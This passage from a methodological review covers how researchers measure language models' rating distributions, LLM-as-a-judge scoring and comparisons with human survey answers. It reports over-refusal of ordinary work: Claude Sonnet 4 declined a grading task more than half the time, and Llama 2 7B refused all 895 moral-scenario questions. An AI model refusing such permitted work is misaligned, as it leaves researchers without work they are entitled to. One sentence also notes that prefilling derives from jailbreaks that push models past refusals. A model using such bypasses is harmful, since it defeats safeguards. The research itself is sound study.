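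The written rating was not always the most probable one. Abassy and colleagues generated each written rating at temperature 0 and compared it with the probabilities over complete ratings. Qwen3 8B wrote its most probable rating for 95% to 99% of statements, depending on the question, but OLMo 3 7B did so for only 58% of statements on a question with a 0–100 scale. Abassy and colleagues attribute such differences partly to slight changes in how the tokenizer split the two sets of prompts, and partly to numbers that take several tokens.

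The second cause is easy to reproduce. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.35 to rating 2, 0.25 to 1, 0.16 to −1, 0.14 to −2 and 0.10 to −3. If the minus sign is a separate token, its probability is the sum for the three negative ratings, 0.40, so the model selects it first at temperature 0. The model then writes −1, although 2 is more than twice as likely. Sampling at temperature 1 avoids this error because each complete rating appears with its own probability.

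*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared whole distributions. OLMo 2 7B answered each of a set of opinion questions 100 times in free-form text, and the distribution of those answers had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.034 from the one implied by its log-probabilities. Sampling error could account for much of a gap this small. OLMo 2 7B was the study's best-performing model on those questions, so the result may not hold for the other models.

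All these comparisons cover open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters. Their results support checking whether the first token matches the written answer for each combination of model and prompt, rather than assuming that the two agree in newer models.

### Ratings and paragraphs on human rights

Samway and colleagues compared ratings with freer written answers. They used GPT-4.1 to generate 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right, covering 24 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, two levels of severity and three settings: normal times, civil unrest and natural disaster. They then used machine translation to extend the set to 1,152 scenarios in eight languages.

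The rating prompt asked whether the action was acceptable and told the model to reply with only a number from 1 to 5. The ratings came from log-probabilities for six of the eleven models and from ten samples for the other five. The paragraph prompt asked the same question but asked for an explanation of at most one paragraph. Each model wrote five paragraphs per scenario at temperature 0.6, and GPT-4.1 placed each paragraph on the five-point scale.

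The Jensen-Shannon divergence between ratings and paragraphs varied greatly by model. It was high in every language for Llama 3.3 70B and low for Qwen 2.5 72B and Qwen 3 235B. Among the languages, English had the third-highest divergence overall and the highest for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2.

Four computer science graduate students also rated 20 of the English scenarios, and their mean rating was 2.86. The next table shows each model's mean minus the human mean in both formats, and the shift from one format to the other.

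| Model | Source of ratings | Rating minus human | Paragraph minus human | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Log-probabilities | +0.34 | +0.18 | −0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Log-probabilities | +0.34 | +0.30 | −0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Log-probabilities | +0.34 | +0.54 | +0.20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Log-probabilities | +0.24 | +0.85 | +0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Log-probabilities | +0.14 | +0.30 | +0.16 |
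| DeepSeek V3 | Log-probabilities | +0.04 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Ten samples | +0.39 | +0.28 | −0.11 |
| Qwen 3 235B | Ten samples | +0.29 | +0.47 | +0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Ten samples | +0.14 | −0.60 | −0.74 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Ten samples | +0.14 | +0.62 | +0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Ten samples | +0.09 | −0.23 | −0.32 |

Samway and colleagues report that none of the eleven models differed significantly from the students in their ratings, but nine did in their paragraphs. They suggest that a model can look well calibrated in a constrained test but diverge in more natural use. The sizes of the gaps support this less clearly than the significance tests do. Mistral Medium 3's gap of 0.39 for ratings was not significant, but its smaller gap of 0.28 for paragraphs was.

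Unequal sample sizes may explain this. The means for the rating format are all multiples of 0.05, which is consistent with averaging 20 whole-number ratings, and the means for the paragraphs are all multiples of 0.01, which is consistent with averaging 100. If the tests treated five paragraphs about one scenario as five independent observations, they overstated the certainty of the paragraph gaps. The students are also a weak standard, because two of them gave the same rating only 21% of the time and their individual means ranged from 2.10 to 3.60. They also answered with numbers, so their task matched only the rating format.

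This design changes both how the researchers extract the answer and what the model has to do. A model could reach one verdict when choosing a number and another when writing a justification, even if every extraction were perfect. The last column of the table helps to separate these explanations. The average size of the shift was 0.37 points for the five models whose ratings came from sampled answers, where a misleading first-token distribution can't be the cause, and 0.27 for the six models measured by log-probabilities. The comparison is rough, with only 20 scenarios and different models in each group, but it indicates that much of the gap comes from the task. A direct test would sample complete replies to the rating prompt from the six log-probability models and compare the distributions from token probabilities, written ratings and paragraphs.

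Temperature and grading also differed. Two people checked GPT-4.1's grades on 100 paragraphs. One matched GPT-4.1 exactly on 80% and the other on 62%, while the two people matched each other on 56%. GPT-4.1 was therefore about as reliable as a person, but any grader's placement of a hedged paragraph on a five-point scale is uncertain.

### What each repair measures

Researchers handle replies that don't open with a rating in several ways, and these methods measure different things. Suppose a model opens with a digit in 4% of replies, and those ratings have a mean of 3.83. In another 66%, it writes "My rating is" before the rating, and those ratings have a mean of 2.40. It refuses in the remaining 30%.

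| Method | Quantity measured | Mean | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renormalised first-token probabilities | Ratings in replies that open with a digit | 3.83 | Hidden |
| Constrained decoding, digits only | The same | 3.83 | Impossible |
| Supplying "My rating is" | Ratings that follow those words | 2.40 | Suppressed |
| Classifying the full text | Ratings in all replies that contain one | 2.48 | 30% |

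A format instruction has no row because it changes the prompt, which could change every number in the example. In *My Answer is C*, stricter instructions generally reduced both refusals and mismatches, so they affected what the models answered as well as where the answer appeared. Instructions are also unreliable. When Cappelletti and colleagues appended a request to answer only with one of the options, first-token accuracy on MMLU rose from 34% to 70% for Gemma 2 9B but fell from 65% to 58% for Mistral Nemo.

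Prefilling, which means supplying the start of the model's answer, was more dependable. Cappelletti and colleagues began each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the next token. The share of MMLU questions on which that token was a valid label rose from 9.5% to 99.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only to 41% for Phi-4, so the probability left on other tokens still needs checking. The technique comes from attacks that make models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse, so in a study of opinions it can produce ratings on questions the model would normally decline to answer.

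Reasoning models need a further step because they normally reason before they answer. *Represented but misread* (2026), which asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text, supplied an empty reasoning block so that the answer came next. This measures how the model answers without reasoning.

Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the required format. If the first token must be one of five digits, sampling follows exactly the model's first-token probabilities for those digits, rescaled to sum to one. The constraint therefore guarantees a valid rating but doesn't make it more representative of the model's normal replies. Forcing a JSON answer combines a constraint with a supplied opening, so it measures the ratings the model gives after that opening.

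Another approach is to let the model write freely and find the rating token afterwards. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of models that grade answers about images, searched for "Score:" in each output and read the probabilities of the digits after it. This worked for at least 95% of outputs from two of its models. Whenever a model writes text before its rating, the probabilities apply only to that reply.

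Only classifying complete replies measures what a user would read, including refusals, but the classifier's errors then affect the results. In *My Answer is C*, searching for an option letter followed by a full stop classified only 55% of replies correctly, and 25% of those from Llama 2 7B. A version of Mistral 7B trained on about 1,000 labelled replies reached 99%. Some replies have no single correct label, such as one that chose "C. A little more positively or D. A lot more positively". A language model used as the classifier can also refuse the task, as Claude Sonnet 4 did more than half the time when Samway and colleagues first tried it for grading.

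Repeated sampling avoids the first-token problem only if the researcher collects and parses the full text. If a program limits each reply to one token and discards everything that isn't a digit, the proportions it records converge to the renormalised first-token distribution, so they have the same problem, plus sampling error. In the example above, the program would discard 96% of the replies, and the mean of the rest would approach 3.83.

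### Wording and option order

Parsing the full text doesn't make an answer independent of how the question is put. *Look at the Text* measured this by shuffling the options of each exam question and calculating the entropy of the answers in bits, where 0 means the same answer in every order:

| Model | First token | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.96 | 0.62 |
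| Gemma 7B | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.04 | 0.68 |

Written answers were steadier in the three models with high mismatch rates, but they still changed with the order of the options. Refusals can also make a model look stable. Llama 2 7B showed no bias towards any option in MMLU's moral scenarios subject because it refused all 895 questions.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) tested eight ways of getting answers from ten newer open-weight models, using 32 million simulated answers to political surveys. The researchers reversed the options and switched between labels and full wording, then measured how well the answers agreed using Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.32 after the supplied opening "My answer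 is". It reached 0.74 with constrained JSON answers and 0.76 when the model classified its own free text. In models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, no method exceeded 0.34. The study excluded results with more than 10% invalid answers, so the figures for different methods may cover different conditions. Still, the low kappa with the supplied opening suggests that fixing where the answer appears does little to reduce sensitivity to option order.

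The effects can be large enough to change practical decisions. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) had 11 open-weight models rate symptoms from 189 interviews. The letters A to D ran from "not at all" to "nearly every day" in some versions and the reverse in others. Reversing the letters changed the share of people flagged for depression by a median of 21 percentage points, and by up to 85. Digits worked better than letters. The median AUROC against the participants' own questionnaires was 0.78 with digits, 0.71 with letters and 0.66 with reversed letters.

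A common remedy is to average over answer orders. *Represented but misread* averaged the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities over both orders. If the difference without any position effect is $d$, and being listed first adds a fixed amount $b$ to an option's advantage, the measured difference is $d+b$ in one order and $d-b$ in the other, and the average is $d$. Reversing a five-point scale doesn't fully remove position effects, because 3 stays in the middle and keeps any advantage that position gives it.

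The language of the prompt can matter even more than order. When Samway and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer the same scenarios in paragraphs, its mean endorsement of limiting rights was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. The judge graded complete answers after they were translated back into English, so a misleading first token can't explain the difference, although translation errors could explain part of it.

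## Grading experiments: single scores, average scores and reasoning before the score

Researchers who use language models to grade text, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge, need to reduce the rating distribution to one score per text. They can take the most likely rating, which is what the model normally writes at temperature 0, or the mean of the distribution. Grading experiments test which of these agrees better with human judgement. Some experiments also let the model reason before it gives a rating.

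### G-Eval and the averaged score

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) made an early case for the mean in *G-EVAL*. They noticed that one digit, such as 3 on a five-point scale, usually dominates a grader's ratings. Models also tend to write whole numbers, so many texts get the same score, and taking the mean can separate them.

GPT-4 did not return token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by drawing 20 answers per text at temperature 1 without top-p truncation. These settings are right for recovering the model's own distribution, but 20 answers leave noticeable noise. If a grader's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.91, as in the earlier examples, the standard error of each mean is 0.20 points, and the scores of two equally good summaries typically differ by about 0.29 points. For GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), Liu and colleagues set the temperature to 0.

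The method's "chain of thought" is a list of evaluation steps that the model wrote from the grading criteria and the researchers put into the prompt. The answer form asked for scores only, so the model did not reason about each summary before rating it.

On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, the average correlations with the human ratings were:

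| Grader | Spearman, single rating | Spearman, mean | Kendall, single rating | Kendall, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.346 | 0.401 | 0.317 | 0.320 |
| GPT-4 | 0.502 | 0.514 | 0.446 | 0.418 |

Using the mean improved Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings, for both models. For GPT-4, however, it lowered Kendall's tau, which counts how many pairs of texts the grader and the human raters put in the same order and how many in opposite orders.

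Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to ties, which count as neither agreement nor disagreement. Suppose human raters rank 100 pairs of texts without ties, and a grader ties 40 of them, ranks 48 correctly and ranks 12 incorrectly. The common version of tau divides the difference between correct and incorrect rankings, 36, by $\sqrt{60 \times 100}$, which gives 0.46. If the mean then breaks the 40 ties and ranks 24 of those pairs correctly, the grader has 72 right and 28 wrong. Tau falls to 0.44, even though 24 out of 40 is better than chance. A comparison between single ratings and means therefore needs a measure that doesn't reward ties.

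### Why the mean usually beats the most likely rating

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested the choice between the mean and the most likely score more broadly. Four graders, including GPT-4o, used a scale of 1 to 9 to rate responses from RewardBench and MT-Bench, two datasets that record which of two responses is better. A grader is accurate if it gives the better response the higher score. The mean was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. This result would be extremely unlikely if the cases were independent coin tosses, but they share graders and datasets, so they amount to fewer than 120 separate tests.

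Wang, Zhang and Choi also compared the two scores when the grader saw both responses together or a whole list of them, and the mean again did better. Their explanation is that the most likely score produces many ties. Take two responses with these distributions:

| Response | 6 | 7 | 8 | Most likely | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 60% | 35% | 7 | 7.3 |
| B | 35% | 60% | 5% | 7 | 6.7 |

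The most likely rating is 7 for both, although the model leans towards 8 for A and towards 6 for B. The mean uses that difference. If a tie counts as half a correct answer, breaking the ties raises accuracy by

$$t\left(b - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $t$ is the share of pairs that tie and $b$ is the share of those ties that the mean breaks correctly. With 20% ties, of which the mean gets 65% right, accuracy rises by 3 percentage points. The mean can also reverse the order of pairs that weren't tied, for better or worse.

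Repeated sampling detects the same difference if there are enough answers. One sampled rating per response puts A ahead of B 54% of the time, ties them 40% and puts B ahead 6%. With ten ratings each, the averages tie or come out in the wrong order only about 1% of the time. If the means differed by 0.05 instead of 0.6, a 95% chance of the right order would take about 670 ratings per response. Log-probabilities need only one request per response, which is their main advantage in grading. Gulati and Wunder found the same kind of benefit in their yes/no audit.

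Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging It, Washing It*, compared the two scores on real documents. GPT-4o mini rated the emissions targets and progress that 1,416 European companies had reported to CDP, an organisation that collects climate disclosures. The researchers then measured how well the scores separated the 147 companies on CDP's "A-List" from the rest:

| Score | Total variation distance | Largest cumulative gap | Wasserstein distance, 0 to 1 |
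|---|---|---|---|
| Single rating | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0.180 |
| Mean from log-probabilities | 0.441 | 0.442 | 0.184 |

Total variation distance is the share of one group's distribution that would have to move to match the other's. The second measure is the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions. Both improved clearly, but the Wasserstein distance hardly changed. This fits Chuang and colleagues' observation that most answer distributions had nearly all their probability on one rating. In those cases, using the mean changes each score only slightly, but enough to separate companies that would otherwise tie. Some of the improvement may come from having more distinct scores, because the first two measures tend to rise when researchers divide the same data more finely.

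### When the most likely rating is the better choice

Whether the mean is the best score depends on how agreement with human ratings is measured. If a grader's distribution correctly describes how likely each human rating is, the most likely rating matches the human one most often, the median has the smallest average absolute error, and the mean has the smallest average squared error. For example, a grader that puts 80% on 4 and 20% on 3 has a mean of 3.8. If the human rating is 4, the most likely rating matches it exactly, while the mean is off by 0.2.

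Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, provide an example. Their method asks for ratings on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100, calculates the mean and converts it to the original scale. They checked whether a grader's scores agreed with its own choices when it compared the same responses directly. A conflict occurs if the grader gives one response a higher score but doesn't prefer it, or gives both the same score but does prefer one. These are the shares of pairs with a conflict:

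| Grader | Single rating | Mean, not renormalised | *TrustJudge* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.65% | 29.50% | 29.15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.73% | 25.31% | 23.75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.32% | 15.77% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 23.18% | 22.60% |

The middle column uses G-Eval's formula, which gives 74% to 95% of the full method's reduction, so averaging contributes more than the finer scale or the renormalisation.

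However, the new scores were not clearly closer to the correct ones. On the five-point scale, the *TrustJudge* score was closer than the single rating to the human-verified score in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the grader. Whole-number ratings have an advantage in this test if the correct scores are also whole numbers. The *TrustJudge* score was closer than the mean that was not renormalised in 60% to 65% of cases. Renormalising therefore changed the scores noticeably but had little effect on conflicts.

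The description in the text is a better guide to implementing this method than the printed formula. The text correctly converts the probabilities into logits before applying the softmax function, whereas the formula applies the exponential to the probabilities themselves. On a scale from 1 to 100, the formula would give 51.3 to a response certain to be rated 100 and 49.7 to one certain to be rated 1. The printed conversion to the original scale also multiplies by 4/99 without adjusting the starting point, so 1 to 100 becomes 0.04 to 4.04 instead of 1 to 5.

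### Combining several graders

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) combines the full distributions of six small open-weight graders before calculating a score. A small trained network sets each grader's weight for each text. Across ten combinations of dataset and rating scale, the average Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.383, compared with 0.304 when all graders had equal weight. The best single grader in each combination averaged 0.341, and the 95% interval for the gain over it included zero. With six more combinations added, the average gain over the best single grader was 0.039, and the correlation improved in 12 of the 16.

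Before combining the graders, the researchers compared the mean with the most likely rating on five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100. The mean did better in most runs that allowed a comparison. Each scale performed best for at least one pairing of grader and dataset.

*JudgeMoE* also tested how much of the distribution the network needs. The average correlations were:

| Information from each grader | Spearman correlation |
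|---|---|
| Most likely rating | 0.263 |
| Mean | 0.310 |
| Both | 0.367 |
| Further summaries of the probabilities | 0.378 |

The last step, from 0.367 to 0.378, was not statistically significant, so the mean and the most likely rating together may contain most of the information useful for predicting a human score. They are not enough for studying the distribution itself, because distributions that share both values can have very different tails.

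*JudgeMoE* is also sensitive to how researchers measure each distribution, because it combines the graders' probabilities with a weighted geometric mean. This lets one grader almost rule out a rating on its own. If two equally weighted graders give rating 4 probabilities of 0.5 and 0.0001, the geometric mean is 0.007 before rescaling, while the ordinary average is 0.25. If ten sampled answers happened to miss a rating, the formula would treat that rating as nearly impossible, so distributions estimated from samples need smoothing or an ordinary average.

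### What grading accuracy measures

Grading accuracy depends on the grader's judgement as well as on the measurement, so a method can recover a poor grader's distribution perfectly and still get low accuracy. Comparing two scores from the same grader on the same texts holds its judgement constant. The mean's advantage in such comparisons is good evidence that the probabilities of the less likely ratings contain information about quality.

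It is weaker evidence that these probabilities have the right size, because accuracy on pairs, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. Rescaling the score distributions of responses A and B above to temperature 0.5 changes their means from 7.3 and 6.7 to 7.25 and 6.75 and lowers each standard deviation from 0.56 to 0.44. A still has the higher mean, so the accuracy is the same. Checking the size of the probabilities requires comparing them with repeated answers to the same prompt, as Contreras and Jian and colleagues did.

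Averaging can't remove a bias that affects the whole distribution. In *G-EVAL*, GPT-4 gave higher average scores to summaries by GPT-3.5 than to summaries by people, even in the group where human judges preferred the human-written ones.

A grader can also pick the better response even when the spread of its scores doesn't reflect how much people disagree. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the spread of a grader's scores only weakly matched human disagreement. *JudgeMoE* reports that its final scores were better calibrated than those of single graders, with an average calibration error of 0.059 compared with at least 0.179, but notes that this does not test the underlying token probabilities. The calibration error also doesn't measure the spread of human opinion, because it compares one predicted score with one human score for each text.

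### Ratings that follow a reasoning trace

When a model reasons before it rates, its distribution has two sources of variation. The model can write different reasoning traces, and after any given trace it can still choose among several ratings. If $c$ stands for a complete reasoning trace, the probability of rating $k$ is

$$p(k) = \sum_c p(c)\,p(k \mid c)$$

The log-probabilities at the rating token give only $p(k \mid c)$, the distribution after the one trace the model wrote. Repeated sampling at temperature 1 gives $p(k)$, because each request produces a new trace.

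Suppose half of a model's traces emphasise a text's strengths and the other half its weaknesses:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a favourable trace | 0% | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 4.0 | 0.45 |
| After a critical trace | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 2.0 | 0.45 |
| Full distribution | 5% | 40% | 10% | 40% | 5% | 3.0 | 1.10 |

Either trace on its own makes the model look confident. The model's split between 2 and 4 is visible only across several traces. The leftover mass does not show this split, because all the probability is on valid ratings in both cases.

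When the text before the rating varies, the solution is to average the rating probabilities over versions of that text, here $m$ independent reasoning traces drawn at temperature 1. Sampling one rating after each trace and counting the results converges on the same distribution, but the random choice of each rating adds noise.

The variance of a single rating is the sum of the variance between traces and the variance within them. The variance between traces is the variance of the conditional means, here 4.0 and 2.0, which is 1.0. The variance within traces is the average variance of the rating after a given trace, here 0.2. Averaging the conditional distributions removes the within-trace variance, so the estimated mean from $m$ traces has variance $1.0/m$, compared with $1.2/m$ when sampling one rating per trace. A standard error of 0.1 requires 100 traces with log-probabilities and 120 without.

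For the mean, then, log-probabilities add little when traces disagree. They help much more if the traces lead to similar ratings. With the same variance of 0.2 within traces, the number of traces required for a standard error of 0.1 would be:

| Mean rating after each kind of trace | Variance between traces | With log-probabilities | Counting sampled ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 and 2.0 | 1.00 | 100 | 120 |
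| 3.5 and 2.5 | 0.25 | 25 | 45 |
| 3.1 and 2.9 | 0.01 | 1 | 21 |

The advantage of log-probabilities also depends on which rating's share the researcher is estimating. In the original example, the variance of the estimated share of rating 4 is $0.16/m$ with log-probabilities and $0.24/m$ with counting. For rating 1, the variances are $0.0025/m$ and $0.0475/m$, so counting requires 19 times as many traces for the same precision. Log-probabilities record the 10% probability of rating 1 on every critical trace, even when the model samples a different rating. They are therefore still worth collecting for rare ratings if the provider returns them for reasoning models.

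These gains disappear if the trace already determines the rating. When a trace ends with "so this deserves a 4", the model puts almost all the probability on 4. The variance within traces is then close to zero, so averaging log-probabilities gives nearly the same result as counting ratings.

Correcting for temperature is also harder when the model reasons before giving a score. The temperature affects every token of the reasoning, so it changes which traces the model writes. Rescaling the probabilities at the rating token corrects only for the temperature's effect on that token. A researcher who wants the distribution at temperature 1 has to generate the traces at temperature 1.

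### How much reasoning narrows the distribution

Wang, Zhang and Choi measured the spread of the scores with and without reasoning. When GPT-4o rated RewardBench responses one at a time, the average standard deviation was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it, on a scale converted to run from 0 to 1. On the original nine-point scale, that is about 0.8 and 0.3 points. They conclude that reasoning can collapse the spread and often makes grading less accurate.

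The two figures measure different things, however, because the study generated only one trace per response, using greedy decoding (equivalent to temperature 0). The 0.039 is therefore the spread after a single trace and leaves out the variation between traces. In the example above, the same procedure would give a standard deviation of 0.45, when the true value is 1.10.

A rough calculation shows how much variation between traces would cancel the narrowing. Treating the averages as if they belonged to one typical response, the standard deviation between traces would have to be

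$$\sqrt{0.103^2 - 0.039^2} \approx 0.095$$

or about 0.76 points on the nine-point scale. If new traces typically moved the mean score by that much, GPT-4o's full distribution would be as wide with reasoning as without it. If they moved it by less, reasoning would narrow the distribution, but by less than the published figures suggest. The study doesn't provide this number, and Wang, Zhang and Choi list combining several traces among the things they did not test.

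The same limitation affects the accuracy result. Without reasoning, the mean reflects the model's full distribution, but with one reasoning trace it reflects only the ratings that remain likely after that trace. If nearly all the probability is on one rating, the mean can do little to separate close pairs. The lower accuracy could come from worse judgement, from using a single trace, or from both. Averaging over many traces would help to distinguish these causes.

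Other experiments on reasoning had mixed results. When Chuang and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for an explanation of at most 40 words before its rating, the total variation distance between A-List companies and the rest fell from 0.442 to 0.395. When the model instead compared companies in pairs, an explanation raised the distance slightly, from 0.472 to 0.486. Each company's pairwise score combined 24 comparisons with different companies, so variation in the explanations could average out, while its rating score relied on one explanation.

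*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared Qwen 3 graders with thinking mode on and off and found that they graded better with it on. Qwen 3 models are trained to reason, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reasoned only because they were prompted to, which may explain part of the difference in results.

Training for reasoning doesn't guarantee better grading. *TrustJudge* compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. With single ratings, the share of conflicts between scores and direct comparisons was 30% for the original and 59% for the reasoning version. Averaging lowered the reasoning version's share only to 54%, and the full method lowered it to 49%. The paper suggests that training on mathematics had damaged the model's ability to grade. Differences between reasoning traces may also contribute. If the model reasons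 afresh for each score and each comparison, two judgements of the same response can conflict because they follow different traces, and averaging over the possible ratings after a single trace can't remove that variation.

### Combining ratings from several traces

Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied graders that reason before choosing between two responses or declaring a tie. They found single judgements noisy, so they sampled several independent reasoning traces, each ending in a verdict. Common ways of combining the verdicts, including a majority vote, gave inconsistent results when ties were allowed.

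Part of the problem is that a vote keeps only the winner. Ten verdicts split into four for A, three for B and three ties give the same result as nine for A and one for B. Dadkhahi and colleagues instead fit a model to all the votes, including the number of ties, so that a narrow lead counts for less than a strong consensus. Their method uses only the verdicts, not token probabilities.

A majority vote has a similar weakness on a rating scale. In the example with favourable and critical traces, ratings 2 and 4 each have a probability of 40%, so the most common rating in a sample is 2 about as often as 4, no matter how many traces are collected. The mean converges to 3.0 with more traces, but the model gives that rating only 10% of the time. The mean is still the more stable score for ranking texts, while describing the model's answers requires the whole distribution.

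A small pilot can show how many traces a study needs. If two kinds of trace are equally common, five traces will all be of the same kind about 6% of the time, and ten traces about 0.2% of the time. Where log-probabilities are available, the pilot can also be used to estimate the variance between and within traces. If the ratings barely change from one trace to the next, a few sets of log-probabilities are enough. If most of the variance is between traces, the study should sample more traces, especially for the texts whose ratings vary most from trace to trace.

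## Comparisons with human survey answers

A researcher can measure a model's rating distribution perfectly and still have a poor estimate of how people would answer. Let $p$ be the model's own distribution under some prompt, $\hat p$ the researcher's estimate of it, and $h$ the distribution of answers in a population. For any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, such as Wasserstein distance,

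$$d(\hat p, h) \le d(\hat p, p) + d(p, h)$$

The first term on the right is measurement error, which log-probabilities nearly eliminate and extra samples reduce. The second is the gap between the model and the population, which better measurement does not change. In Jian and colleagues' experiment, the gap between models and people was at least 13 times the difference between the two methods.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models' token probabilities with people's answers to US opinion surveys in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* For each question, they divided the Wasserstein distance between the model's and people's answer distributions by its largest possible value and subtracted this from 1, so a score of 1 means the distributions are identical. Durmus and colleagues extended the comparison to other countries the same year and found that the model concentrated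 its probability on a few options, while people's answers were more spread out.

### Three ways of asking for a group's answers

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested whether this concentration depends on how researchers obtain the distribution. They asked models to answer as a particular group, such as Democrats, and collected three kinds of output:

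- the token probabilities of the option letters
- a sequence of 30 simulated answers in one response, such as "ABBBAABD"
- a stated distribution, in which the model writes out a percentage for each option

Like any batch of answers in one response, the sequence is not repeated sampling, which would approach the token probabilities instead.

The questions came from three sources. One set of 100 covered contentious topics in US surveys, with answers from six demographic groups. Another 100 came from international surveys. For the third, 346 people rated how likely they were to read books from a list of 235, on a four-point scale. The error measure was total variation distance:

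| Model | Token probabilities | Same, temperature fitted to people | 30-answer sequence | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude Opus | – | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Claude Haiku | – | – | 0.309 | 0.254 |

Giving every option the same probability had an error of 0.363, so the unadjusted token probabilities were worse than ignoring the question altogether.

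In a simpler experiment that helps explain this, the researchers told a model the probability that a biased coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the given odds, although the sequences and stated percentages were close to them. Wagner and Abend's argument applies here: a model trained to give good responses may give the most likely answer when the prompt asks for a single answer.

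Meister and colleagues conclude that log-probabilities systematically underestimate how well models align with human groups. This is right if alignment means being able to describe a group's opinions. However, token probabilities do not underestimate how likely the model is to give each answer to the same prompt.

Sampling noise could explain part of the gap between sequences and stated distributions. Thirty answers drawn from the true human distribution would have an average error of 0.115. If independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, thirty answers sampled perfectly from GPT-4's stated distribution would have an average error of about 0.256. Sampling noise could therefore explain roughly half of the difference between GPT-4's error of 0.229 for stated distributions and 0.278 for sequences. For Claude Opus, it could explain only about a quarter of the difference.

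Even the best of these results are modest. Four people per question guessed the groups' answers on the US surveys and the book ratings. Their average error was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated distributions. Meister and colleagues consider the human guesses a weak standard because people are known to misjudge the opinions of the opposing party. The models also exaggerated group differences. Given only the group's name, they gave Democrats a 25% chance of being "very likely" to read a book, but the real figure was 12%. Adding the group's real answers to five similar questions reduced this error.

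### Stated distributions and repeated answers

Two later studies compared stated distributions with repeated sampling. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) used 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 US adults. They divided respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender, which gave 1,680 combinations of question and group. For each combination, GPT-4o mini answered 20 times as a member of the group, giving a justification before each answer. In a separate request, it stated the group's distribution of answers.

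The stated distribution was closer to the survey than the simulated individuals' answers in 77% of cases by Wasserstein distance, with an average improvement of 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1. The main difference was in the spread. Compared with the human answers, the standard deviation was on average 0.042 higher for the stated distributions and 0.423 lower for the simulated individuals. In many cases, all 20 simulated people gave the same answer. This helped only when the real group was nearly unanimous, because the stated distributions then tended to be too wide.

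Small samples exaggerate divergence and can miss rare answers, but Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, found the same pattern with 500 answers per question at temperature 1. One part of their study used 144 moral scenarios, which 727 US adults rated from −4 to 4. The other used 36 questions about family and gender roles from a survey in 32 countries. Besides asking for percentages, the researchers asked models to estimate the mean and standard deviation of people's answers, then built a distribution from a normal curve cut off at the ends of the scale. The total variation distances from the human answers were:

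| Questions and model | 500 answers | Stated percentages | Stated mean and SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral scenarios, GPT-5 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Moral scenarios, GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Moral scenarios, GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Moral scenarios, Qwen 3 32B | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Family roles, GPT-4.1 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Family roles, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

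Some models are worse than others at stating percentages. Qwen 3 32B gave usable percentages for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. Its percentages and those of GPT-3.5 were further from people's answers, measured by Wasserstein distance, than the answers the models gave under repeated sampling. Asking for just a mean and standard deviation was more reliable for these models.

The comparison on the moral scenarios is confounded because the repeated prompt had the model give its own rating, while the other prompts were about how people would respond. The gap was still large on the family questions, which mostly avoid this problem because the repeated prompt had the model answer as one randomly selected survey participant, so both requests were about people.

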